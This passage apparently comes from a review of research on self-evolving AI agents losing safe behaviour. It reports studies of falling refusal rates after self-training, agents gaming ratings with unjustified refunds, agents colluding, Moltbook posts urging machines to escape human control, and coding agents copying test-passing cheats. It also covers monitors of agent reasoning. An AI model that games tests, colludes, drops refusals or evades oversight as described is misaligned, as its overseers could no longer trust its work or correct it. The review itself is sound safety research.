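Iacob and colleagues responded with an adversarial pool. When a reviewer loses its place, the program collects the machine-written papers it had accepted and rewards later candidates for rejecting them. A candidate's score becomes half its accuracy on good papers from the anchor, plus a quarter of its accuracy on bad ones, plus a quarter of the share of the pool it rejects. This can change which candidate wins:

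| Candidate | Accuracy on good papers | Accuracy on bad papers | Share of pool rejected | Score without pool | Score with pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 80% | 20% | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Strict | 70% | 90% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The guarantee weakens because the pool changes after each replacement. The new bound also subtracts the largest change a new pool can cause in any candidate's score. If a new pool changes a reviewer's rejection rate by up to 40 percentage points, the reviewer's score can change by 0.10. With η = 0.03, the successor to an evaluator scoring 0.80 could then score as low as 0.64, instead of 0.74.

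In the experiment, the pool led the program to choose a reviewer that accepted 32% of the human-written test papers and about 30% of the machine-written ones. The conferences had accepted half of the human-written papers, so the two rates were close partly because the reviewer rejected too many of those papers. It agreed with the conference decisions on 80% of them, compared with 84% for the reviewer it replaced and 88% for the baseline's reviewer.

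Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good. If the machine-written papers were worse on average, a reviewer that accepted 30% of them would still be too lenient. The pool can't correct this, because reviewers are rewarded for rejecting every paper in it, regardless of quality. People would have to grade some of the machine-written papers to find the right rate.

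### What the anchors leave out

Iacob and colleagues report no tests of whether their agents stayed safe, and their rule for replacing evaluators wouldn't detect a loss of safety, because none of the anchors measures safety. A reviewer that learns from patches labelled by test results gets no training signal to reject a patch that passes every test but opens a security hole. Zhang and colleagues warned in the Darwin Gödel Machine paper that if a benchmark omits safety, the search could amplify misaligned behaviour over successive generations. Technical limits on what a self-modifying program may change are a separate safeguard.

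Developers could add safety as another role with its own anchor, but the system ranks each agent folder by its average score over all roles, so gains in other roles could offset a loss in safety. With coding, reviewing and safety weighted equally, a folder that gained 0.20 in coding and lost 0.10 in safety would rise in the ranking. The approval rule that Feng and colleagues studied avoids this by rejecting any update that lowers one measure by more than its tolerance, however much the others improve. Developers could set the tolerance for a safety measure to zero.

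The writer and the prover, which writes mathematical proofs, have no anchor of their own. The reviewer or grader is anchored to human decisions, which keep it accurate on human-written or previously graded work, but it then judges new work of a kind the anchor may not contain. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators can drift if the anchor is weak or biased, and that even a good anchor confines them to its own standards.

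The results on proofs show how hard it is to check this second step. Three automated graders scored proofs of 20 olympiad problems. All three gave full marks to 55% of the proofs from a human-designed system. For the co-evolved prover, the two outside graders gave full marks to 40% and 45% of the proofs, while the grader that had evolved alongside it did so for 60%. The co-evolved prover had the highest average mark of any system only when that grader was on the panel.

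The difference is three or four proofs, so it could be due to chance. The co-evolved grader had also agreed most closely with human grades on the anchor's test examples, so it may have recognised good proofs that the other graders scored too low. But it may also have made the same mistakes as the prover. No human graded these proofs, so the results don't show which of these two explanations is correct.

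## Loss of safe behaviour in agents that train themselves

Absolute Zero and the Red Queen Gödel Machine check the quality of an agent's work, but not whether the agent still refuses harmful requests. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran such checks on several existing systems in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They call it misevolution when an agent's self-evolution deviates in unintended ways and leads to undesirable or harmful outcomes. The term covers changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows). Misevolution can happen without an attacker or harmful training data.

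### Refusals before and after self-training

Shao and colleagues compared four published Absolute Zero models with the models they were trained from. They used HarmBench (400 harmful requests), HEx-PHI (300), SALAD-Bench (about 21,300) and, for the two coding models, RedCode-Gen (160 requests for malware). Other language models judged the responses.

| Starting model | HarmBench, safe | HEx-PHI, safe | SALAD-Bench, safe | RedCode-Gen, refused |
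|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Base | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

All 14 scores fell. The smallest drop, from 59.0% to 56.3%, is eight responses out of 300 and could be due to chance. SALAD-Bench has so many requests that chance can't explain its drops of 5.7 to 9.4 points.

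The largest change was in responses to malware requests. The smaller coding model refused 50 of the 160 requests before self-training and one afterwards, while its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, rose from 19.9% to 31.7%. Any response containing code counted as a failure to refuse, even if the code was useless, so the counts don't measure how much working malware the model wrote.

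To see when the loss happened, Shao and colleagues repeated the training of the two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps and ran HarmBench every 10 steps. The share of safe responses declined gradually over the whole run.

SEAgent, which operates a computer by mouse and keyboard, showed a similar loss. A second model writes harder training tasks for it as it improves. After this training, the share of 140 risky tasks that SEAgent completed unsafely rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. For example, it had previously refused to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers, but after training it opened an image editor and started work. The unsafe completion rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing website tasks and fell on CAPTCHA tasks, though each category had only about 14 tasks.

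Part of this increase may be due to greater skill. SEAgent's success rate on ordinary image-editing tasks rose from 23.1% to 42.3%, so it could have completed more harmful edits without being more willing to attempt them. But a separate measure of the agent's intent to do the unsafe task, as judged by GPT-4o, also got worse in most categories.

The alarming reasoning that the Absolute Zero team noticed in its Llama version is much weaker evidence. While inventing a puzzle, the model wrote that its aim was to outsmart intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. This may just be a dramatic description of the proposer's job, and one passage can't show whether self-play made such reasoning more common. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that self-play could do so, because nobody supervises the steps between a task and its answer, and each round may reinforce whatever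 reasoning came before a success.

### Unsafe lessons from memory

An agent can also lose safe behaviour without any change to its weights. SE-Agent, a coding system unrelated to SEAgent, writes down strategies from past work and adds them to its prompt. Shao and colleagues ran it with the model Qwen3-Coder-480B for three rounds on software problems written by people, and the number it solved rose from 23 to 30 out of 50. They then gave the model the malware requests from RedCode-Gen. It refused 99.4% of them without the strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, so fewer than half of the lost refusals led to one.

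The strategies also made the prompt much longer, which can affect a model's behaviour by itself. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They had agents collect memories from harmless web and household tasks, then gave them harmful ones. With seven models and three benchmarks, the agents carried out more of the harmful tasks in all 21 comparisons. For five of the models, the researchers also replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. These are the shares of harmful web tasks that the agents carried out:

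| Model | No memories | Memories of harmless tasks | Same length, no memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the memories therefore caused most of the increase. Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which a safe response had become unsafe and found that the memories had usually supplied a procedure for completing a task. In household tests with Claude, however, 38.9% of the changes had little to do with caution. They happened mainly because the memories corrected the format of the agent's commands, so that a harmful task that had previously failed now succeeded.

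An agent can also learn from its memories to pursue good feedback even when doing so harms the user or the company. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and ratings. In one, refunds had succeeded 99.5% of the time and explaining company policy 2% of the time. When a customer then asked about the exchange policy, the agent issued a full refund. In one run, GPT-5 made this kind of mistake in 14 of the 40 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39. None of the seven models tested made this kind of mistake without a memory.

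This is evidence that models copy behaviour that earned good ratings. However, people had written the ratings, and the service agent's prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90. In a more realistic version, language models played the customer, the service agent and the rater for 100 rounds. The agent behaved well until it gave an unjustified refund and received a high rating. By round 60, its performance on ten test questions had fallen sharply.

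Shao and colleagues also found that agents created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of tests on average, and that automatically optimising a coding workflow cut the refusal rate from 36.3% to 5.6%.

### Testing assistants that update themselves

Most of these experiments used safety benchmarks designed for agents that don't change. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) designed *SEABENCH* to test whether a useful lesson from one task causes harm in a later one. The agent is a personal assistant with access to a fictional person's email, calendar, finances and health records. In each of 48 sequences, it does five ordinary tasks and may update its standing instructions, memory procedures or tools. The agent and a copy that never updated itself then take five safety tests with updates switched off. Model weights stay fixed throughout, and the feedback on the ordinary tasks covers only how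 well the agent completed them.

The tests check for privacy violations, invented facts, skipped confirmations, and information or rules carried into the wrong setting. One agent, for example, wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only if the caller asked it to. Every safety test has a safe solution, so an agent never has to choose between success and caution.

Das and colleagues ran the sequences with Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. Updating raised task completion on the 720 safety tests from 35.7% to 47.2%. The updated agents failed 316 of the tests on safety, and the unchanged copies failed none.

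That contrast exaggerates the effect, because the researchers started with tests that the unchanged agent had passed and rewrote them to find cases where only the updated agent failed. A fairer comparison includes all 3,435 versions of the tests that they tried. The updated agents failed 1,105 of these (32%) and the unchanged agents failed 833 (24%). Even this may overstate the difference, since the researchers were looking for failures by updated agents, but it suggests that updating made an existing problem worse.

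Agents that updated their tools failed most often, in 55.8% of the final tests, compared with 38.8% for those that updated their standing instructions and 37.1% for those that updated their memory. Das and colleagues also built a monitor that reads Kimi's reasoning before it responds. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. The monitor worked less well for tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in the tool's code.

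### Self-made signals or further training

A weakness of the Absolute Zero results is that the models may have lost only a superficial habit of refusing. Two of the four starting models were base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants, and all four gave unsafe responses to about a third of the HarmBench requests before self-play began.

In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) tested three models that developers had already trained as assistants, which refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests. They trained these models further with two self-training methods, Absolute Zero and EVOL-RL. After 500 steps, the models refused only about 70% to 75%. Under EVOL-RL, for instance, Qwen3-4B's refusal rate fell from 99.0% to 69.9%. Self-training can therefore weaken safe behaviour even in models that start with high refusal rates.

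But the loss doesn't always happen. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured six self-trained models in *ANCHOR* while testing an outside supervisor. These figures are for the models without the supervisor:

| Starting model | Self-training method | Attack success | Resistance to reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Absolute Zero | 15.6% → 24.1% | 53.7% → 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Absolute Zero | 20.9% → 19.7% | 56.1% → 36.6% |
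| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Absolute Zero | 18.2% → 21.1% | 58.5% → 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Absolute Zero | 13.7% → 15.6% | 73.2% → 65.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | R-Zero | 20.1% → 16.0% | 56.1% → 29.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | R-Zero | 19.2% → 12.8% | 61.0% → 34.1% |

Attack success rose in three models and fell in three. The two models trained with R-Zero, another proposer-and-solver method, became better at resisting harmful requests but much worse at resisting shortcuts suggested by their memories. Testing only one of these abilities would have misled a developer about the other.

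Qi and colleagues showed that ordinary further training on harmless examples can also weaken refusals, so self-training might reduce safety only because it is more training.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to train a control copy of the same starting model with the same algorithm, for the same number of steps, on tasks and answers written by people. If refusals fell equally in both copies, further training would be enough to explain the decline. If they fell more in the self-trained copy, the self-made tasks would account for the difference. A third copy, trained on self-made tasks with an intrinsic reward, would show whether removing the outside check on answers reduces refusals further.

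None of these studies includes that control group. The closest is a test in which Shao and colleagues kept the self-made data and changed the algorithm. They collected the problems that the 7-billion-parameter coding model had solved correctly during self-play and trained a fresh copy to imitate the solutions. The copy's HarmBench score fell from 70.5% to 52.3%, compared with 63.5% after self-play, even though the data contained no harmful content. Reinforcement learning therefore did less damage than imitation, but both copies learned from self-made tasks.

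A rough version of the missing comparison would take little work. Absolute Zero compares its model with others trained on problems that people selected, and someone could run the same safety benchmarks on those models. The training methods differ in other ways, so this wouldn't settle the question, but a large difference in refusals would be informative.

The memory studies compare agents with and without self-made memories. But people or researchers' software supplied the tasks the agents learned from, so the results don't depend on an agent inventing its own goals. Memories that people wrote about the same harmless tasks might have the same effect.

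### Forgetting and selection for success

One proposed mechanism is forgetting. A model uses the same weights for programming and for refusing, so an update that improves its programming can also make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Training does not correct this if the tasks include no harmful requests.

Liu and colleagues identified a small set of internal features, less than 2% of the total, that contributed to refusals. Switching them off in the Llama model cut its refusal rate from 96.2% to 48.7%, while changing the same number of random features had no consistent effect. When the researchers kept the refusal features close to their original state during self-training, refusals stayed above 95% and task scores rose as much as before. At least in these small models, self-training can therefore improve skill without this loss of safe behaviour.

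Forgotten refusals may also be fairly easy to recover. One Absolute Zero model's HarmBench score fell from 64.0% before self-play to 59.5% after it. Shao and colleagues then trained the model on 1,000 examples of safe behaviour, and its score rose to 62.8%. They call this a partial recovery, but the remaining gap is five responses out of 400, which could easily be due to chance.

Selection for task success can explain the memory results, but forgetting can't, because the weights never changed. An agent saves what helped it finish tasks, and when those tasks are harmless, it has no reason to save an example of when to stop. Zhao and colleagues found that adding memories of refusals greatly reduced the harm, but the agents then also refused more harmless tasks. Shao and colleagues got a smaller improvement by telling SE-Agent to treat its memories only as references, which raised its refusal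 rate from 54.4% to 66.9% without reducing the number of software problems it solved.

Selection may contribute to the loss in self-trained models too. In Absolute Zero, a refusal would presumably count as a badly formatted response and score −1, so training would discourage any refusal that occurred. If selection is the cause, rewarding safety should reverse the effect even when the model makes its own training data. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports such a case. Small models trained on attacks generated to target their current weaknesses, and automated classifiers scored their responses, providing a safety signal that Absolute Zero lacks. The models' safety improved by 41.2% on attack datasets, and they remained helpful.

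### Gradual decline or a tipping point

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) propose in *Alignment Tipping Process* that an agent can abruptly stop behaving safely. At first the agent follows the rules from its original training. Breaking a rule sometimes brings more reward than following it, each success makes another violation more likely, and eventually recent rewards outweigh the original training. The process can happen within one agent or spread as agents copy each other.

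To test a single agent, the researchers let it solve mathematics problems either directly, which deducted 0.2 points, or with a coding tool, which deducted 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool was therefore worth using if it raised the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points on a hard problem, or by more than about 42 on an easy one. The researchers had trained a version of Qwen3-4B to use the tool. After five rounds of easy problems, it used the tool on only 17.2% of hard problems, down from 57.3%, and its accuracy on them fell from 59.2% to 45.2%.

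The agent developed this harmful habit gradually. Its tool use fell in every round, to 41.4%, 32.5%, 26.8%, 22.3% and then 17.2%, with the largest drop at the start. The agent's experience was stored only in its prompt, so deleting that history should restore the original behaviour.

The evidence for tipping is better in groups. Han and colleagues had eight agents repeatedly decide whether to collude, after training some of them not to. In one game, colluders multiply their money by 1.2 if enough agents join in and by 0.8 if too few do, while the others keep what they have. If *p* is the chance that collusion succeeds, colluding pays on average when

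1.2*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*) > 1, which means *p* > 0.5

When success requires four colluders, an agent needs at least three of the other seven to join it. If each of them colludes independently with the same probability, the chance of success reaches one half when that probability is about 36%. The same calculation gives a break-even point for each of the group sizes tested:

| Colluders needed | Break-even probability for each other agent | Collusion over three rounds |
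|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | Rose |
| 4 | 36% | Rose |
| 6 | 64% | Fell |
| 8 | 91% | Fell |

Early failures discourage collusion when its rate is below the break-even point, while early successes encourage more of it at higher rates. When four colluders were needed, the most effective training lowered collusion from 76.8% to 35.7%. This left the group almost exactly at the break-even point, and collusion then rose again. In one recorded game, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third.

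The researchers built this threshold into the game's payoffs, so the result doesn't show that ordinary self-training has one. In the self-training experiments, safety declined gradually, and in Liu and colleagues' runs it levelled off. The closest thing to a tipping point outside these games is the customer service agent that collapsed after one generous refund, in a single run. How often developers need to test depends on whether the decline is gradual or sudden. Occasional checks against the original model can reveal a slow decline, but an agent that learns from every interaction could change its behaviour between two checks.

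## The argument that closed agent societies must lose safety

Most of the self-trained models in the previous section became less safe, but some did not. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue that under certain conditions the loss is unavoidable. They describe a trilemma, in which no society of agents can have all three of these properties:

- **Continuous self-evolution:** the agents keep learning from their own interactions.
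- **Complete isolation:** they receive no human labels or other outside correction.
- **Safety invariance:** they stay aligned with human values throughout.

"Anthropic safety" in the paper's subtitle means safety by human standards and is unrelated to the company Anthropic. Wang and colleagues count factual accuracy as part of safety, along with ethical behaviour.

### From a safety standard to an information limit

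The argument starts with a reference distribution, π\*, which gives every possible text the probability that an ideally safe system would output it. Almost all of the probability is on safe texts. The distribution serves only as a standard for comparison, so nobody needs to be able to write it down.

Wang and colleagues measure the agents' distance from this standard by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If *P* is the distribution of the agents' outputs in a given round, the divergence is

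D(π\* ‖ *P*) = the sum, over all texts *z*, of π\*(*z*) × log(π\*(*z*) / *P*(*z*))

The divergence is the average, over texts an ideal system would write, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the ideal system is to write each text than the agents are. It is zero if the agents and the ideal system have identical distributions, large if the agents rarely write something the ideal system often writes, and infinite if they never write it.

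Each round of self-evolution then has two steps:

1. The agents together write *N* texts. They may filter these texts, but only by criteria that depend on their own current state.
2. Every agent retrains on the result, adjusting its weights to make those texts as probable as possible.

Under the isolation condition, the human standard affects the agents' next state only through their current state, so whatever they know about human values was in them at the start. The data processing inequality is a standard theorem that processing a message can't add information about its source, just as copying a photocopy can't restore a detail that the first copy lost. The information in the agents' state about the human standard therefore can't increase from one round to the next.

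This step is sound, but it doesn't prove any loss, because the information may stay the same. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* describes this kind of limit as a ceiling, and points out that different search procedures can make different parts of the same information usable. Agents could therefore become safer without learning anything new about human values. A model that usually recognises harmful requests but sometimes helps anyway might train itself to act on what it recognises. Majority voting works in a similar way when it raises a model's accuracy without an answer key.

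The theorem is also stated in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one uncertain thing narrows down another, but Wang and colleagues define the human standard as a single fixed distribution. If that distribution couldn't have been different, its mutual information with the agents is zero in every round, and the theorem reduces to the statement that zero is no greater than zero. The inequality is informative only if several human standards were possible and each would have led to different starting agents.

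### How a finite sample can erase a behaviour

The second half of the argument is meant to show that safety declines. It relies on the fact that agents retrain on a limited number of samples, which can leave out rare behaviours. A behaviour with probability *p* is absent from *N* independent samples with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose each text that agents write has a 1 in 1,000 chance of including a warning to ask a doctor before changing a medicine's dose, and the agents write 1,000 texts. The chance that none includes the warning is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. If the agents are then retrained on those texts and reproduce the frequencies in them, a warning that is missing from the texts can't return in any later round. When this process repeats, the chance that the warning has disappeared for good is about 73% after five rounds and 91% after 20.

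More common behaviours last much longer. If the warning started in 5% of texts, the chance of losing it within 20 rounds would be about 1%. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved that, in simple models of this kind, the time to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original data. They concluded that fairly frequent words could take a very large number of rounds to forget.

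Experiments with image generators show that such losses can happen, and that counting the outputs in a category can miss them. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained a series of clothing-picture generators, each on a mixture of real images and randomly altered images from the previous generator. After six rounds, more than a fifth of the pictures still counted as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. If language models behave similarly, the number of refusals could stay steady while the clearest ones became rarer.

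Language models do more than copy frequencies. They usually start each round from their existing weights, and they generalise from similar texts, so a behaviour can survive a round in which it never appears. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that if neither a behaviour nor anything close to it appears in the samples, its expected probability falls by at least a fixed fraction, apart from a small error term. This is plausible for refusals when agents never send one another harmful requests, since nothing in the training data would then reinforce refusing. But the assumption takes for granted the forgetting that the argument is supposed to explain.

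The assumption also covers only the rounds in which the behaviour is missing. In the example, the warning appears at least once in the other 63% of cases, where its average share rises to about 0.16%. These gains exactly offset the losses, so the expected share stays at 0.1%. Suresh and colleagues show that when there are only two behaviours, one that starts with probability *p* eventually disappears with probability 1 − *p* and takes over completely with probability *p*. A rare behaviour will therefore almost certainly vanish, but sampling does not generally favour unsafe behaviour over safe behaviour.

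Random loss can make a model safer. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests and repeatedly retrains on samples of its own responses to them. Sampling alone would eventually eliminate the harmful responses in 99 runs out of 100. Yet a model in the previous section that started at the same refusal rate lost more than a quarter of its refusals through self-training. Random loss can't easily explain that drop, which needs a cause that works against refusals in particular, such as forgetting or selection for task success.

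The formal theorem is also narrower than the trilemma. It assumes that some safe behaviour has already become so rare that *N* samples will often miss it, and Wang and colleagues don't prove that every society reaches this stage. They conclude that isolated self-evolution "typically" moves towards worse safety, which is much weaker than the claim in their abstract that a safe, isolated and self-evolving society is impossible.

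### Divergence without harm

Even a proof that the divergence must grow wouldn't show that the agents become more dangerous. Consider three systems responding to one harmful request. The reference system splits its refusals evenly between plain ones and ones that suggest where to find help:

| System | Plain refusal | Refusal with a suggestion | Harmful answer | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
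| Reference | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0 |
| Blunt | 98% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 1.30 |
| Unsafe | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.18 |

The blunt system gives a harmful answer only once in 1,000 times, but its divergence is about seven times that of the unsafe system because it has nearly stopped making suggestions. Wang and colleagues distinguish a move towards unsafe outputs from a narrowing of the safe ones, but both increase the divergence, and a developer would worry far more about the first.

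### Safeguards that agents carry with them

Agents cut off from new human input can still have safeguards that people built in earlier. Liu and colleagues' method of protecting a model's refusal features is an example, because the information it used came entirely from the starting model, not from the self-made tasks. Their short runs on small models show that self-training can preserve a safety property without continual human correction. The runs don't show that the protection would last indefinitely, but nothing in the proof rules out preserving it over longer periods.

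A system can also be isolated from one standard but not another. Running a program in a Python interpreter shows an agent whether the program works, but not whether it should write malware. Absolute Zero may therefore be nearly isolated from human standards on harmful requests, even though it has an excellent outside check on its answers. Any outside check that carries information about the relevant standard breaks the isolation condition, so the theorem no longer applies. Even a little information may be enough to matter, since answers to 1% of the problems prevented a collapse in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment with a changing judge.

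Jiang's survey found that safety had eroded along every path of self-modification that researchers had tested, but it concludes that nobody knows whether a loop with no human input to its goals, feedback, updates or actions could preserve a safety property.

### Moltbook

Wang and colleagues' first evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote there, much as people do on Reddit. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, software that prompts an agent every few hours to browse the site and decide whether to contribute.

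The paper describes six kinds of failure, each with an example. Agents joined an invented religion called Crustafarianism and wrote doctrines for it. They praised a post by an account named WinWard that urged machines to break free of human control. In a thread about destroying human civilisation, some agents added details to the plan under the guise of hypothetical analysis. One agent posted what looked like a secret key for an OpenAI account, and others joked about it but also advised replacing it. Another agent repeated an irrelevant compliment several times in reply to a call for AIs to overthrow humanity. Several agents developed a proposal to replace English with a compact language of 256 symbols.

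These are selected examples, without counts or a comparison over time, so they can't show that safety declined. At least one of the problems was widespread enough for others to find independently. For *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) collected 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from the site's first 12 days and found passwords and account keys among them.

Moltbook was also far from isolated. People could instruct their agents to post, although *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the platform as having no human users in the interaction loop. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that the agents also worked elsewhere as personal assistants and coding tools. A security flaw let people post directly under any agent's name.

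*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to estimate how much humans influenced the agents. An agent that follows its schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person prompting it would make the intervals uneven. Li divided the standard deviation of each agent's intervals by their average, so an agent that posts every four hours on average, with a standard deviation of one hour, scores 0.25. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1.0 as human-influenced. The rest were unclear.

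None of six phenomena that attracted wide attention began with a clearly autonomous agent. The first post about Crustafarianism came from an account with irregular timing. Crustafarianism's share of posts fell from 0.51% to 0.18% after a shutdown that forced operators to reconnect their agents. WinWard was one of four accounts that together wrote 32% of all comments, nearly all of them on one day, and Li attributes their activity to a bot farm. Two of Wang and colleagues' main examples may therefore reflect what people told agents to do.

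Timing is only indirect evidence, because a person can write posts for an agent to publish on schedule, and an autonomous agent can post irregularly. Li's separate measures based on content and account ownership didn't correlate with the timing scores. Still, the site clearly had enough human involvement to break the isolation condition.

The theorem's other main assumption also fails, since Wang and colleagues describe no step in which Moltbook's agents retrained on one another's posts. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) attributes an agent's behaviour there mainly to SOUL.md, a text file that sets out its personality. Some agents can edit this file, and some have reportedly drifted in personality or become hostile as a result. Agents may also respond to feedback, since Brach and colleagues cite evidence that agents' posts shifted towards content that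 earned upvotes. So some self-evolution is possible on Moltbook, but it isn't the repeated retraining in the proof. Agents also had few sustained conversations through which they could have influenced one another. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post, and that agents returned each other's comments only about 1% of the time.

Brach and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on Moltbook posts and measured its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models avoid common falsehoods. Accuracy fell from 36.6% to 18.7% in the most intensive version of the training. But training on the same number of Reddit posts lowered it to 21.4%, and in the lightest version Reddit did slightly more damage than Moltbook. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from training on social media posts in general. The experiment included only one round of training, so it doesn't show what several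 generations of retraining would do.

### Measured decline in two systems

Wang and colleagues' second source of evidence is an experiment with two groups of agents based on the model Qwen3-8B. In one, a proposer and a solver trained each other by reinforcement learning. In the other, agents discussed a topic and stored summaries in memory. After each of 20 rounds, the researchers tested the agents on 50 harmful requests, using an automated attack that searches for wording to get past refusals, and on the 817 questions in TruthfulQA.

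Both groups became easier to attack and less truthful. In the reinforcement learning group, the average harm score for responses to the attacks rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). The memory group's resistance to attack declined more slowly, but its truthfulness fell faster, perhaps because the summaries repeated and reinforced factual errors.

The starting score of 3.6 means the attack already produced quite harmful responses before any self-evolution. The experiment therefore shows weak defences getting weaker, but doesn't test whether a safe society must become unsafe. Like the studies in the previous section, it lacks a control group trained on tasks written by people.

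Neither method matches the theorem closely. The reinforcement learning system follows *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026), which uses an outside search engine to supply facts. Wang and colleagues count factual accuracy as safety, so the search engine breaks the isolation condition for half of what they measured. *Dr. Zero* also trains on rewards and penalises large departures from a reference model, whereas the proof assumes that agents imitate their own samples without constraint.

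The memory system follows *EvolveR* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), whose original agent can search an outside knowledge base and earns rewards for matching known correct answers. Wang and colleagues' version relies on conversations between agents instead, which makes it more closed. But it stores summaries in memory rather than retraining on a random sample, so the calculation about missing samples doesn't apply to it.

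The results add to the evidence that self-training often weakens safety, but they don't show that the mechanism in the proof is responsible. To test this directly, researchers could seal off a group of agents, retrain them only on their own texts and count rare safe and unsafe behaviours in every round. If lost coverage were the cause, the rarest behaviours of both kinds should disappear first, and larger samples should delay the loss.

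### What each remedy gives up

Wang and colleagues propose four remedies but test none. The first is an outside verifier that removes unsafe or false texts before the agents train on them. It could apply fixed rules or pass a sample to human reviewers. The agents would then no longer be fully isolated, and they would depend on the verifier's quality. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds that, in the long run, a model trained on filtered output converges to the verifier's knowledge. A stricter filter changes only how fast this happens. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves that selection even speeds up the loss of diversity when each verifier sees only a small, biased part of the real data, as might happen if hospitals couldn't pool their records.

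The second remedy is to compare the agents regularly with the original model and restore an earlier version if they have changed too much. This limits continuous self-evolution, because every reset discards some of what the agents learned. The agents can stay isolated from people, since the saved model already contains the safety information. But they can then be no safer than that model, and the comparison could flag useful changes as well as harmful ones.

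The third remedy is to keep the agents' outputs varied. Adding data from outside would do this but give up isolation. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely outputs more common, gives up none of the three properties, so it couldn't be a complete solution if the trilemma were strictly true. It could still slow the loss of rare behaviours. If it applied directly to the choice of whether to include the medical warning, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 would increase the warning's probability from 0.1% to about 1%, and a set of 1,000 samples would almost always include it. The same change would also increase the probability of an equally rare unsafe behaviour to about 1%.

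The last remedy is to make agents forget, either by weakening old knowledge and deleting the oldest memories or by removing content that a safety check flags as harmful. Routine forgetting loses some of the progress that continuous self-evolution is supposed to accumulate. It could also make agents less safe, because their oldest knowledge is often the closest to what people taught them, including when to refuse. Targeted removal avoids this problem only if the safety check is reliable. If people maintain that check, the society is no longer isolated.

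## How reward hacking spreads from agent to agent

The trilemma concerns a society of agents that drifts from human standards together, but a fault can also begin in one agent and spread to the rest. A lone agent can pick up shortcuts from its own memories, which Shi and colleagues call deployment-time reward hacking, but those shortcuts stay with that agent. In a population, agents read one another's code, notes and plans, so the others can build on a shortcut that one of them finds. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) introduces the term "misalignment contagion" for the risk that such faults pass from model to model through interaction, without any training.

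Two studies from autumn 2026 measured how reward hacking spreads between coding agents. In these studies, a reward hack is a program that passes the tests without solving the task. The agents learned from examples that other agents had written, but the problems came from existing collections and the researchers' software ran the tests.

### One accepted cheat

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing each experiment's predictions and analysis in advance. The agents worked on programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Vaid forbade the agents to get around the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

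Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds. Each agent could open a record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. The software labelled code "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it hadn't. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

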